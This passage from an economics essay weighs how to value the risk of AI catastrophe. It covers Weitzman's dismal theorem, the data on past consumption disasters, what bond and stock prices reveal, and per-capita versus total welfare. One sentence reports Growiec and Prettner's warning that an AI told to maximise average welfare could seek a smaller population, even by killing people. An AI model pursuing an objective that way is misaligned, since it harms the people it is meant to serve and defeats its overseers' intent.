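| 2.1 | 32% | 0.8% | 167% | 20% |
| 2 | 33% | 1% | infinite | 21% |

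The three disasters look almost the same in the second column, but their loss shares range from a third to infinity. Telling a b of 2.5 from a b of 2.1 with reasonable confidence would take data on well over a hundred disasters of the same kind. In a simple version of Weitzman's argument, even a little doubt about b is enough to make the expected loss infinite. If there is a 99 percent chance that b is 2.5 and a 1 percent chance that it is 2, the expected loss is infinite.

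Most of the 167 percent comes from outcomes that almost never happen. If the utility function were flat below 0.1 percent of today's US consumption, about $40 a year, the loss share would halve to 83 percent. The chance of a disaster that severe is one in two million, so a simulation that drew 100,000 random disasters would usually include none that bad. Weitzman warns that simulations of climate damage can miss the tail this way, and recommends sampling the worst cases more often.

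Gamma matters as much as b does. The general formula is

loss share = 1 / [6 · (b + 1 − gamma)]

which is infinite when b is no larger than gamma − 1. With b = 2, a planner whose gamma is 3 faces an infinite expected loss, whereas for a planner whose gamma is 2 the loss share is 17 percent.

Later growth lowers the loss share but doesn't change the threshold at which it becomes infinite. If the disaster struck just as AI arrived and consumption then grew at 10 percent a year, as in Jones's second model, the loss share would be 3 percent for b = 2.5 and 14 percent for b = 2.1, but still infinite for b = 2.

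### When a loss counts as worse than extinction

A loss share of 167 percent means that the disaster is on average worse than everyone dying, even though nobody dies in this example. This happens because Jones's utility function reaches zero, the utility of being dead, at about 28 percent of today's US consumption, or about $11,000 a year. Billions of people live on less, and taken literally, the function implies that they would be better off dead. At a tenth of today's consumption, about $4,000 a year, utility is −43.5, so dropping to that level from today's counts as more than eight times as bad as dying.

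Jones gives a reason to distrust the function well above that level. He repeats the economist Sherwin Rosen's point that a year of life should be worth at least a year's consumption, since people would surely give up their consumption to have it. With gamma = 3, the function violates this condition when consumption falls below 48 percent of today's level. Its constant comes from how Americans with average consumption value small risks, which is weak evidence about someone who has lost nine tenths of their consumption.

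The simplest repair is Weitzman's: hold utility at zero for any consumption below 28 percent, so that no outcome is worse than extinction. The loss share becomes

(1 − D^(b−2)) / [6 · (b − 2)]

with D = 0.28, which gives the last column of the table. At b = 2 the loss share is now 21 percent instead of infinite, and lowering b further raises it only gradually.

A cap of this kind is justified near the level of consumption at which people starve, because a further fall cannot hurt them once they are dead. But people can live on far less than $11,000 a year, and capping Jones's function treats someone with $10,000 a year as if they were already dead. If poor people's lives are worth living, their utility should be positive all the way down to starvation, which would require a function with a different shape. So the fact that the 21 percent is finite doesn't make it a good estimate.

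The cap would also be wrong for lives that are worse than death. A catastrophe that left people in lasting agony could reasonably have a loss share above 1, but a planner who caps every loss at extinction would treat it as no worse than painless extinction. Anyone who applies the cap should therefore be willing to argue that such outcomes are impossible or too unlikely to matter.

Even with the cap, the spread of outcomes affects the loss share. A disaster that always destroys a third of consumption has a loss share of 10 percent. The capped disaster with b = 2 also destroys a third of consumption on average, but its loss share is about twice as large.

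### Objections to the theorem

In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), Yale climate economist William Nordhaus agrees that Weitzman makes an important point about how analysts choose distributions. But he concludes that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which many uncertain situations do not meet. In a later paper, he explains that an infinite expected loss comes from combining a fat tail with unlimited exposure. The worked example supports his argument. With b = 2.5, the ratio of old to new consumption follows a power law and consumption can fall arbitrarily close to zero, yet the loss share is only 33 percent.

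Weitzman accepts some of this in advance. If the probability people assign to large values of s falls faster than any power of 1/s, the price is finite, though it depends heavily on those beliefs. He also says that firm knowledge of a limit on total damage is a legitimate way to avoid an infinite price. But he places the burden of proof on whoever leaves the tail out. The Old Canard (2014), a blog, quotes Nordhaus conceding that data often provide little or no information about how likely extreme events are. That makes it hard to show that the theorem's conditions fail in a particular case.

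A physical limit on the hazard isn't enough either, because the harm it causes may still be unknown. Weitzman compares two formulas for the damage from warming that are almost identical at low temperatures. If both take away 2.5 percent of consumption at 2.5°C, then at 20°C one leaves 38 percent and the other leaves 20 percent. On Jones's function with gamma = 3, the first outcome is a life half as good as today's and the second is worse than death. Similarly, someone who knew exactly how capable AI systems could become would still not know how much harm they could cause.

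Weitzman wants analysts to judge case by case whether the theorem matters, based on how much they know. Astronomers know enough about orbits and past collisions to give a large asteroid strike a tiny probability. He puts it at about one ten-thousandth of his very rough 1 percent chance of more than 20°C of warming. He has less data on genetically modified crops but sees a general reason not to worry much, because evolution has already tried countless combinations of genes. He judges climate change more worrying than the other dangers on his list, but of those he works through only asteroids and crops, and does not examine computer systems. By his test, the theorem seems likely to matter for AI, because there are no past AI takeovers to count and researchers disagree about whether anything would limit the damage.

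*On welfare frameworks and catastrophic climate risks* (Millner, 2013) sorts criticisms of the theorem into three kinds: doubts about its relevance to cost-benefit analysis, challenges to the fat tail, and questions about how the utility function behaves. The working-paper version accepts the first two kinds as formally valid.

Weitzman's infinite price is for a single unit of consumption that is certain to arrive. Once people had secured any guaranteed amount, their consumption could never fall below it, so the next unit would have a finite price and nobody should give up everything they own. No policy can actually provide this guarantee, because a disaster that destroyed almost everything would probably destroy the stores as well. The infinite price therefore applies to something nobody can buy, which supports the charge that it is irrelevant.

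A more fundamental objection is to the utility function. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Marcel Priebsch make a version of it in *Bliss, Catastrophe, and Rational Policy* (2014), where they point out that gambles with infinite expected utility contradict the axioms of expected utility theory. Their reasoning also applies to losses. If an outcome X has an expected utility of minus infinity, a planner must reject any plan with a one in a trillion chance of X in favour of any plan without it, however good the first plan is otherwise.

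If every plan carries some chance of X, the planner cannot rank the plans at all. This is the more serious problem for decisions about AI, because giving up AI does not remove the risk of nuclear war or a terrible pandemic, and AI might help prevent either. Weitzman similarly asks how to compare the tail of global warming with the tails of proposed remedies such as nuclear power and engineering the climate.

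Arrow and Priebsch write that one can avoid the contradiction by excluding fat-tailed gambles or by using a utility function with both a ceiling and a floor. They choose the second. No function with a constant gamma has both, because utility has no floor if gamma is 1 or more and no ceiling if it is 1 or less. So gamma has to be low for the very poor and higher for the rich, a pattern Arrow had proposed in 1965. They add that the axioms of the statistician Leonard Savage, which are among the most influential, imply bounded utility, and that Savage seems to have overlooked this in the first edition of his book. He noted it in a footnote to the second.

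This is a strong reason to reject infinite losses, but it doesn't determine how low the floor should be. Even with a floor, the price of a sure unit is infinite if the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as consumption nears zero. Robert Pindyck objected to this assumption in a 2011 article on fat and thin tails, which Arrow and Priebsch cite. He argued that marginal utility should have a limit, so that an extra dollar is worth only a finite amount however poor people become. Arrow and Priebsch's notes imply that such a limit requires gamma to fall to zero as consumption does.

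In the worked example with b = 2, the expected loss was infinite. If an extra dollar can be worth at most 1,000 times what it is worth today, the loss share is 44 percent. It rises to 82 percent if the limit is a million times, and to 121 percent if it is a billion times. Pindyck's limit therefore makes the loss finite, but the result depends on the limit chosen, so Weitzman's complaint about arbitrary bounds still applies. Weitzman (2011) later argued that other mathematical structures would lead to similar conclusions. He found it disturbing that standard cost-benefit analysis seemed unaffected by extreme possibilities.

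The choice of limit is not entirely arbitrary, though, because evidence could narrow it. A limit of 1,000 starts to apply at an income of about $4,000 a year, and a limit of a million at about $400. People live on incomes in that range, so researchers could study how they trade money against risk. No one could gather similar evidence for incomes of $40 a year, which account for much of the 167 percent.

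### Why deaths have a natural limit

A disaster cannot kill more people than are alive, so deaths alone can never give a loss share above 1.

If z in the worked example is the fraction of people who survive, instead of the fraction of consumption that remains, the loss share is the average fraction of people who die. This share is 29 percent for b = 2.5, 32 percent for b = 2.1 and 33 percent for b = 2. It does not depend on gamma, and no value of b makes it infinite.

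The tail also contributes far less to the total expected loss when disasters kill people than when they reduce consumption. With b = 2.1, there is a 0.8 percent chance that less than a tenth of consumption or population remains. These disasters account for 83 percent of the expected loss for consumption but about 2 percent for population, because in this framework killing 99 percent of people is only slightly worse than killing 90 percent. The average death toll is therefore enough to calculate the loss share for an engineered pathogen, as long as the survivors' lives go on as before.

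When infrastructure collapses, a large enough fall in consumption also kills people. A model that included those deaths would limit the loss where the utility function is least reliable, and would not have to treat life on $11,000 a year as worse than death.

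## What can past economic disasters tell us about AI catastrophes?

The losses that countries have already suffered can help us estimate how fat the tail of consumption losses might be. Finance economists have collected data on *consumption disasters*, which are rare, large falls in a country's consumption or output, usually of 10 percent or more. They wanted to know why stocks earn so much more than safe government bonds.

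The gap between the two returns is the *equity premium*, and over the long run it has been about 5 percentage points a year or more. Stocks are riskier than bonds, but the ordinary ups and downs of consumption are too small to explain such a gap. If consumption growth varies by about 2 percentage points from year to year, standard theory with gamma = 3 gives a premium of only 0.1 points. In 1988 Thomas Rietz suggested that investors also fear a crash far worse than anything in recent American data. Robert Barro revived the idea in 2006 by testing it against the disasters that hit many countries in the 20th century.

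Suppose a disaster has a probability p of arriving each year and destroys a share f of consumption, and that stocks lose the same share of their value. The disaster then adds roughly this much to the equity premium:

p · average of { f · [(1 − f)^(−gamma) − 1] }

The term (1 − f)^(−gamma) is the value of an extra dollar after the disaster relative to its value before. Because a dollar is worth more to people when they are poorer, investors want a high return on an asset that collapses in a disaster and accept a low return on one that keeps its value. The risk of disaster also lowers the safe interest rate by p times the average of the term in square brackets.

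### What the record shows

Barro and José Ursúa (2008) assembled long series of consumption and output for a panel of countries. They found that declines of 10 percent or more start in about 3.6 percent of years, or once every 28 years in a typical country. The average decline is about 21 percent.

If every disaster were exactly 21 percent in size, the formula would give a premium of only 0.8 points for gamma = 3. Most of the premium has to come from much larger disasters. Barro and Tao Jin (2011) therefore fitted a power law to the sizes, like the one with exponent b in the earlier worked example. The table shows how much the exponent matters if disasters of 10 percent or more arrive at the historical rate.

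| Sizes of disasters | Average fall | Chance that a disaster takes more than half | Equity premium, gamma = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same | 21% | 0% | 0.8 points |
| Power law, exponent 7 | 21% | 1.6% | 1.7 points |
| Power law, exponent 4 | 28% | 9.5% | 9.9 points |

An exponent of 7 matches the average fall, but Barro and Jin found that the largest disasters follow a fatter tail, with an exponent of about 4. Working backwards from a premium of 5 points, they estimated that gamma is close to 3, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2 to 4. The premium is finite only if the exponent is larger than gamma, so the top of that interval is about where the infinite losses that worried Weitzman begin.

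These calculations treat the losses as permanent. Nakamura, Steinsson, Barro and Ursúa (2013) let disasters unfold over several years and allowed for recovery. They found that countries later regain about half of what they lose. Such disasters frighten investors less, so the model produces a smaller premium, and matching the observed premium requires a higher gamma.

Martin and Pindyck explain that Barro and Ursúa count disasters in historical data, whereas Robert Pindyck and Neng Wang (2013) infer the frequency and size of disasters from a model fitted to economic and financial data. Pindyck and Wang's estimates imply a shock about every 16 months, with an average loss of about 4 percent, which corresponds to an exponent of about 23. A loss of more than 10 percent then has about a 6 percent chance each year, higher than in the historical panel. But a loss of more than half would happen less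 than once in ten million years.

In the historical panel, an exponent of 7 implies that a country suffers such a loss about once in 1,700 years, and an exponent of 4 implies about once in 290. Greece lost more than half of its consumption in the Second World War, so the once-in-ten-million-years figure is hard to believe for countries in general. Both approaches can account for a sizable equity premium with gamma near 3, yet their estimates of how often the disasters that matter most here occur differ by a factor of thousands, so we evidently can't determine how fat the tail is from the stock market.

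### What carries over to AI

The estimate of gamma is the most useful result in this literature. Martin and Pindyck report that research in finance and macroeconomics generally puts it between 2 and 5. In Jones's second model, with 10 percent growth and unchanged mortality, Barro and Jin's interval of 2 to 4 gives risk cutoffs from 4.9 percent down to 1.0 percent. This range is wide but excludes the 35 percent cutoff that Jones gets with nearly logarithmic utility.

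The estimate of gamma depends on the disaster record, since a different tail or a faster recovery would change the value needed to match the premium. It also reflects how investors feel about becoming much poorer, while Jones's planner uses gamma mainly to decide how much becoming much richer is worth, so the same value may not fit both.

The frequencies are much harder to apply to AI. Two world wars and the Great Depression dominate the record, so the large sample of national disasters contains only a few independent global events. None of their causes resembles a loss of control over AI, and we can't infer how often that would happen from an annual rate of 3.6 percent.

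Past disasters are also a poor guide to how large an AI catastrophe could be. A country ruined by war could usually trade with and borrow from others that were still working. The record includes no collapse of the whole world economy at once, and it can't include an extinction. Barro (2014) studied an environmental catastrophe alongside ordinary consumption disasters but, as Martin and Pindyck point out, gave both the same distribution of sizes and added their probabilities. Doing this for AI would mean assuming that an AI catastrophe would be similar in size to a 20th-century war or depression.

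A severity distribution based only on consumption also leaves out most of the harm in some of the disasters on record. Martin and Pindyck note that several of the largest came from major wars, and that the deaths probably reduced welfare more than the lost consumption did. By their conversion formula with gamma = 2, killing 4 percent of a country's people is about as bad as the average consumption disaster.

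The method used to study past economic disasters applies to AI better than the numbers do. It separates how often disasters happen from how large they are, estimates the tail of the distribution, and measures how much of the loss is permanent. The same questions apply to a partial catastrophe caused by AI, but answering them requires other evidence.

### What investors can and cannot price

Asset prices reflect expectations about the future, so they might contain information about AI that history lacks. But extinction is a special case because no one would be left to collect the payoffs. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) explain how this affects prices. An asset's price is the average of its future payoffs, each weighted by how much investors would value money at that moment. The weight is zero after extinction, so if the chance of extinction by 2040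 rises, all assets that pay out in 2040 lose the same proportion of their value and their relative prices stay the same.

Unlike extinction, a survivable disaster would leave people badly wanting money. As such a disaster becomes more likely, an asset that would still pay out afterwards becomes more valuable, while one that would fail in the disaster becomes less valuable. We can therefore learn something about survivable losses by comparing the values of the two assets.

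Extinction risk raises interest rates, since people who may not be alive later have less reason to save. But survivable losses can lower them. The next table shows the change in the safe interest rate if each of these events has a 1 percent chance of happening every year, assuming gamma = 2 and investors who don't care about money after their death.

| Event | Change in the safe interest rate |
|---|---|
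| Everyone dies | +1.0 points |
| Half of people die, survivors' consumption unchanged | +0.5 points |
| Nobody dies, everyone's consumption falls by 29% | −1.0 points |
| Nobody dies, everyone's consumption halves | −3.0 points |

An engineered pathogen and a failed power grid would have opposite effects on interest rates. If extinction and a 29 percent fall in consumption were equally likely, the two effects would cancel out and leave the rate unchanged. An investor who saw no change might conclude that markets expect no danger.

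### AI stocks as insurance

*Hedging the Singularity* applies the disaster approach to stock prices. Andrew Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, wrote the specification and a preface, and AI agents generated nearly everything else. In the model, each year has a small chance p of a "singularity", a sudden jump in AI productivity. The singularity kills everyone with probability ξ. Otherwise, total consumption rises by 50 percent, while ordinary investors' consumption falls by 25 percent. The gains go to the owners of private AI capital, which ordinary investors cannot buy.

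Investors can buy shares in listed AI companies, which at first pay 15 percent of all dividends. A survivable singularity raises that share to 32 percent of a larger total, so dividends from AI stocks more than triple. If relative risk aversion (gamma) is 4, a 25 percent fall in consumption also makes each dollar about 3.2 times as valuable. AI stocks pay most when investors most want the money, so investors will accept a high price for them, much as they do for insurance.

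When the model excludes extinction risk, a 1 percent yearly chance of a singularity makes AI stocks trade at 26.5 times their dividends and other stocks at 13.3 times, a ratio of 2. At a 0.1 percent chance, the ratio falls to 1.1. In principle, one could therefore use the model to estimate from share prices how much investors fear a partial catastrophe.

It also shows how little we can learn about extinction from those prices. The ratio of AI stocks' valuation to that of other stocks is 1.7 whether the yearly chance of a singularity is 1 percent and a fifth of singularities kill everyone, or the chance is 0.8 percent and none do. Investors face a 0.8 percent chance of a survivable loss in both cases, and the first case's additional 0.2 percent chance of extinction hardly changes the valuations. They are 20.5 for AI stocks and 12.0 for the rest with that risk, and 21.2 and 12.3 without it.

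AI valuations are a poor test of whether investors buy AI stocks as a hedge against catastrophe. *Hedging the Singularity* points out that the Nasdaq, a technology-heavy index, has risen about 50 percent more than the S&P 500 since 2015, which fits the hedging explanation. But faster profit growth explains part of the difference, and the S&P 500 is also full of companies exposed to AI. Investors who only expect AI companies to earn large profits would pay high prices too.

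In the model, a household that cannot insure itself may want to stop AI even when a singularity would probably make it richer. In one example with gamma = 10, the household gives up 1 percent of its consumption forever to prevent a singularity that, if people survive, has a 70 percent chance of benefiting it. Chen warns in the preface that the general proposition is wrong as written and holds only if extinction risk is left out. The setup gives extinction a utility of zero but omits Jones's constant ū, so extinction counts as an improvement.

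The other result concerns transfers. Suppose AI raises total consumption tenfold but leaves ordinary households with a twentieth of their former share, so that their consumption halves. A 30 percent tax on the AI owners would then make these households 3.5 times as rich as they were before AI, even if more than a quarter of the revenue was wasted. This kind of partial catastrophe is unusual because the resources to undo it exist from the first day, although it is uncertain whether anyone would collect the tax.

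### Interest rates and AI forecasts

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that interest rates are a better place to look than stocks. They use a standard rule for the safe interest rate after inflation:

r = ρ + gamma · g

where ρ is the discount rate, including the chance of dying, and g is the growth of consumption. People who expect to be much richer see less point in saving, and so do people who expect to be dead. With log utility and a ρ of 1 percent, growth of 1 percent a year gives an interest rate of 2 percent. Growth of 30 percent a year, their threshold for transformative AI, would give 31 percent.

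Chow and colleagues support the link between growth and interest rates with inflation-protected bonds and with surveys of forecasters covering 89 countries. Rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low when they first made the argument online. They suggested that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview recorded in March, Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations had not shown up in interest rates.

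Chow and colleagues focus on two cases, explosive growth and extinction. Partial catastrophes suggest a third explanation, because they can offset the effect of growth on interest rates. With gamma = 2, one extra percentage point of expected growth raises the interest rate by 2 points, and a 0.67 percent yearly chance that consumption halves lowers it by the same amount. Chow and colleagues allow for this, showing that greater uncertainty about consumption can lower the rate even when average growth rises. They also list cases in which growth might not raise rates at all, for example if people care only about their consumption relative to others', or if new products keep extra spending as valuable as before.

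Andrews and Farboodi studied how bond yields moved when AI companies released major new models. The July 2026 revision of their paper covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term US government bond yields fell around these dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and were still lower six weeks later. The falls were concentrated around the 17 releases after which forecasters on Metaculus expected general AI sooner. Yields did not change significantly around the other 13.

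The evidence is only suggestive. When all the releases are pooled, the result for the 15 trading days either side of a release is still statistically significant after correcting for testing many bonds at once, though only at the 10 percent level in the stricter of two tests. The result for 30 days is not significant after the correction. Many other things also move bond markets, and 30 events is a small sample.

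If the falls are real, they are the opposite of what Chow and colleagues would predict. In a simple model with gamma = 2, Andrews and Farboodi calculate that the average release lowered either expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 percentage points. An extreme outcome here means either extinction or a world so rich that money no longer matters. Over 30 releases, the second figure adds up to almost 3 percentage points a year, which they consider surprisingly large.

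Fear of a survivable disaster could produce the same fall in yields with a smaller change in beliefs. If investors came to fear that AI might halve consumption, the yearly chance they assign to this would have to rise by only about 0.03 percentage points per release, or 1 point over all 30. The same fall in yields could therefore mean that investors think extinction is less likely or that they think a partial catastrophe is more likely. The simple model cannot distinguish between these explanations because it assumes that uncertainty about the logarithm of consumption follows a bell curve, and it leaves out rare large falls.

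Andrews and Farboodi compared the prices of ordinary government bonds with those of inflation-protected bonds that mature on the same date. A change in the chance of extinction alone would leave the ratio of the two prices unchanged, but the ratio rose at long maturities. Something else must have changed too, possibly expected inflation.

The second piece of evidence is the spread, the extra yield that companies pay on their debt. It should widen if investors fear a disaster in which companies go bankrupt. It narrowed slightly around the releases that brought forecasts of general AI closer and widened around the others. This is evidence against a growing fear of economic collapse among investors, but the spread is hard to interpret because AI news also changes the fortunes of particular companies.

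Yields might also fall because the gains from AI go to people who don't hold safe bonds. A 2026 paper by Caleb Maresca (abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, 2026) models this possibility. In the model, growth rises from 2 to 11 percent a year, but the safe interest rate drops to nearly zero and the equity premium grows from 6 percent to over 20. Bondholders could then suffer a partial catastrophe while the economy as a whole booms.

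A wider sample makes any of these readings less certain. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, added open models, which anyone may download and modify, for a total of 47 releases. Yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around closed releases and rose by about as much around open ones, so the overall effect was close to zero. Forecasts of when general AI will arrive moved similarly around both kinds of release, so the changes in yields are unlikely to reflect only how close general AI seemed.

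## Should welfare be counted per person or in total?

Asset prices reflect what money is worth to the people who are alive to spend it. A planner also has to decide how to count the people who die. Suppose a disaster kills half the population and leaves the survivors' consumption unchanged. *Total welfare*, the sum of everyone's wellbeing, halves, while *per-capita welfare*, the average among survivors, stays the same.

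Average welfare can rise after a disaster, because survivors inherit the land, buildings and machines of the dead. If half the population dies, land and capital per person double. In a standard model where workers earn two thirds of all income, this raises output per person by a factor of 2^(1/3), or 26 percent. With Jones's utility function and gamma = 2, a survivor's utility rises from 6 to 6.2. Per-capita welfare is then 3 percent higher than before the disaster, while total welfare is 48 percent lower.

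### What the average leaves out

If a planner counts only average welfare, the number of deaths makes no difference as long as someone survives. A disaster that kills 99 percent of people has a loss share of zero if the survivors live as well as before. If the last 1 percent die too, the loss share jumps to 1, but only by convention, because a world without people has no average. Growiec and Prettner, who use per-capita welfare in their calculations, set welfare in an empty world to zero.

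The binary extinction term is therefore exactly right for a per-capita planner, at least for disasters that only kill people. But this planner sees no benefit in longer lives. If gamma is 2 and births and deaths balance before AI arrives, the per-capita planner's cutoff stays at 4.9 percent even when AI halves mortality, while the cutoff for Jones's planner rises to 29 percent.

Growiec and Prettner warn that an AI instructed to maximise average welfare would prefer a small population, and could pursue one by anything from birth control to "outright killing". Maximising total welfare instead favours an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living, a result the philosopher Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion.

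Averaging over whole lives avoids the first problem. In a population where everyone would live for 80 years at a utility of 6 a year, each life would be worth 480. If a disaster strikes when everyone is 40 and kills half of them, the victims' lives are worth 240 each and the average is 360. If it kills everyone, the average is 240. Killing half the population is therefore half as bad as killing everyone, because the dead still count in the average, with shorter lives. The per-capita rule omits this loss only because it drops the dead from the average.

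### Rules between the average and the total

Growiec and Prettner also give a general formula that has both rules as special cases. Leaving aside inequality, welfare at each date is

N^ν · u(c)

where N is the population and ν is a number between 0 and 1. Setting ν to 1 gives total welfare, and setting it to 0 gives per-capita welfare. If a disaster kills a share x of people and the population stays smaller by that share, the loss share is 1 − (1 − x)^ν.

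The last column of the table shows the highest chance of losing half of humanity in a disaster that Jones's planner would accept in exchange for 10 percent growth. These values assume gamma = 2, no change in mortality, and births that balance deaths. The cutoff for extinction is 4.9 percent in every row.

| Rule | Loss share if half die | Loss share if 99% die | Added by the last 1% | Acceptable chance that half die |
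|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare (ν = 1) | 50% | 99% | 1 point | 10% |
| ν = 0.5 | 29% | 90% | 10 points | 17% |
| ν = 0.1 | 7% | 37% | 63 points | 73% |
| Per-capita welfare (ν = 0) | 0% | 0% | 100 points | 100% |

A lower ν gives more weight to the last deaths. This may seem to support a comparison in Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) between peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and a war that kills everyone. Parfit expected most people to see the bigger difference between peace and the first war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was far bigger.

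Parfit was concerned with everyone who might live later if a few people survived. That reason doesn't depend on a low ν, and a planner who counts total welfare can accept it. The last 1 percent has so little weight in the top row because the calculation assumes that a population cut to a hundredth of its size stays that small forever. With a low ν, the last deaths dominate because the first 99 percent have so little weight. Two planners could therefore agree that extinction is much worse than near-extinction and still disagree widely about how bad a disaster that kills half of humanity would be.

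It also matters whether N counts the people alive at one time or everyone who ever lives. Méjean, Pottier and colleagues (2017), in *Intergenerational equity under catastrophic climate change*, count everyone who ever lives. They multiply the average welfare of all generations by the total number of people raised to a power β. Suppose 100 people have lived at a utility of 6, and another 100 would live at 6.5 if humanity survived. Extinction before the second group is born reduces welfare by 52 percent if β = 1, but by only 4 percent if β = 0, because welfare is then just the average, which falls from 6.25 to 6.

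Whether welfare is counted per person or in total can change which policy a model favors. The Paris School of Economics' *How ethical choices shape policies in the context of climate risks?* uses a climate model in which warming can cause a catastrophe, and compares letting emissions grow with limiting warming to 3°C or 2°C. A stronger preference for a large population always led to a more ambitious policy. With the strongest preference, the model almost always selected the 2°C limit, even when the risk was low.

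*Critical-level utilitarianism* keeps the sum over people but lowers what each life contributes to it. Welfare is

N · [u(c) − u(c̄)]

where c̄ is the consumption at which adding one more person leaves total welfare unchanged. If c̄ is a quarter of today's US average, or about $10,000 a year, then u(c̄) is 3 for gamma = 2, and an average American contributes 3 units instead of 6. Killing half of the population still destroys half of welfare, and the last 1 percent still count for 1 percent. The rule does change how lives trade off against consumption. Each life is worth less, so the cutoff for extinction risk rises from 4.9 to 8.7 percent.

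Applied this way, the rule has the ugly implication that the death of anyone who consumes less than $10,000 a year counts as a gain, because that person contributes a negative amount. Martin and Pindyck decided against a critical level partly because consumption in their model can fall below it, and partly because they saw no obvious way to choose it. The problem of counting deaths as gains is smaller if the planner uses the level only to judge whether adding a new person is good. The planner then subtracts it once from each person's lifetime welfare, and an early death still takes away all the good years that person had left.

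### One large disaster or many separate deaths

If a million people each have a 1 percent chance of dying, the expected number of deaths is 10,000, whether their risks are independent or come from a single event that threatens them all. With independent risks, the actual number of deaths will almost certainly be within a few hundred of 10,000. With a single event, there is a 99 percent chance that nobody dies and a 1 percent chance that everyone does.

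*Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) defines *catastrophe aversion* as a preference for the less spread-out distribution of deaths when the expected number is the same. A catastrophe-averse person would consider a chance of losing a million people together worse than the same expected loss spread over many independent risks. The opposite preference is catastrophe acceptance. On this definition, one event certain to kill a million people is no worse than a million separate deaths that are equally certain, because only the total in each possible outcome matters.

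A planner who maximises expected total welfare is neutral between risks with the same expected death toll. So is standard cost-benefit analysis, which multiplies expected deaths by the value of a statistical life. Rheinberger and Treich quote the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's example of three problems. The first is certain to kill 200 people, the second has a 50 percent chance of killing 400, and the third has a one in a million chance of killing 200 million. Each has an expected toll of 200 deaths. Sunstein would deal with the third problem first, because he thinks the death of two thirds of Americans would harm society far more than a million times as much as the death of 200.

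Concern for fairness can conflict with avoiding catastrophe. The decision analyst Ralph Keeney showed in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) that a planner who wants to share risks equally must be willing to gamble with the number of deaths. Suppose one of two people is certain to die and the other is safe, so exactly one dies. Giving each an independent 50 percent risk instead would be fairer, but it would create a 25 percent chance that both die, along with a 25 percent chance that neither does.

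Keeney's result requires independent risks, as Rheinberger and Treich point out. If a coin toss decides which of two people dies, each has a 50 percent chance of dying and exactly one of them will die, so the risk is fair and avoids catastrophe. The risks people face in an AI takeover are highly correlated, so Keeney's conflict need not apply. For example, if regions relied on different AI systems with unrelated faults, everyone could face the same risk of an infrastructure failure with less chance of it hitting everyone at once. This would help less against an AI that was trying to kill people.

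Bommier and Zuber (2008), in *Can preferences for catastrophe avoidance reconcile social discounting with intergenerational equity?*, offer a rule that allows for catastrophe aversion. In the form Rheinberger and Treich give, welfare in each outcome is

(1/ε) · [1 − (1 − ε·u₁) · (1 − ε·u₂) · …]

with one factor for each person. Take two people again, and let utility be 1 for someone alive and 0 for someone dead. One survivor is worth 1 and two survivors are worth 2 − ε, so the second adds less than the first if ε is positive. A coin toss that kills both or neither has an expected value of 1 − ε/2, compared with 1 for the toss that always kills one. The planner therefore prefers to lose one person for certain.

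The objection is that such a planner can overrule everyone affected. Suppose the chance that both die falls from 50 to 49 percent. Both people then prefer this shared risk to the toss that picks one victim. With ε = 0.1, the shared risk has a value of 0.51 × 1.9, or about 0.97, while the toss has a value of 1, so the planner imposes the toss against both people's wishes. Rheinberger and Treich also note that the value of a policy can depend on people it does not affect. Under Bommier and Zuber's rule with a positive ε, saving someone in one country is worth less if more people are alive elsewhere.

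A stronger argument for aversion is that extinction differs from a large number of deaths. Growiec and Prettner observe that people can make up for individual deaths by having children, which is impossible if everyone dies. They suggest that humanity may therefore be less willing to risk extinction than individuals are to risk their own deaths.

### What people say they prefer

Most surveys find little catastrophe aversion. Of the 19 results that Rheinberger and Treich tabulate, 13 show acceptance, three show aversion and three are mixed. In one study of 222 people, 20 percent thought that 25 to 30 deaths in a single London Underground accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents, while 67 percent thought the separate accidents were worse.

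Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott found the opposite in *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk* (1982). They asked whether one unidentified person in a group of 100 should die for certain, or all 100 should face an independent 1 percent risk of death. Of 118 people, 100 approved of the certain death. When other researchers later repeated the question, 42 of 53 people chose the 1 percent risk for everyone.

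Wording also affects which outcomes people choose. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, a disease threatens 600 people. One programme would leave exactly 400 dead, and the other has a two in three chance of leaving all 600 dead and a one in three chance of saving everyone. 78 percent of people chose the gamble when the description mentioned deaths, but 72 percent chose the certain outcome when it mentioned lives saved.

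These answers are a weak guide to AI risk because the choices were hypothetical and most involved fewer than 1,000 deaths. Rheinberger and Treich suggest that people accept catastrophes partly because they dislike dooming some while others live, an inequality that disappears if everyone dies. This concern makes sense for a family choosing whether to fly together, since nobody is left to grieve if the plane crashes, but it seems a poor reason to prefer a chance of human extinction.

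Ordinary economic behaviour may not settle the question either. *Models-as-usual for unusual risks?* (Bommier, Lanz and Zuber, 2015) compares a planner who is neutral towards risks to total welfare over time with one who is averse to them. Both can account for the same economy when pollution carries no risk of collapse. When pollution does carry that risk, the choice between them greatly affects how much pollution to prevent, as Méjean and colleagues report.

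### When rearranging severities matters

Jones's planner, who counts total welfare, is indifferent between the three risks in the next table. Most other rules assign the three risks different expected losses. Under the rule in the bottom row, harm grows with the number of deaths raised to the power 0.84, an exponent Rheinberger estimated in a 2010 experiment on road accidents.

| Rule | 4% chance that all die | 8% chance that half die | 40% chance that a tenth die |
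|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | 4.0% | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| ν = 0.5 | 4.0% | 2.3% | 2.1% |
| Per-capita welfare | 4.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Deaths to the power 0.84 | 4.0% | 4.5% | 5.8% |

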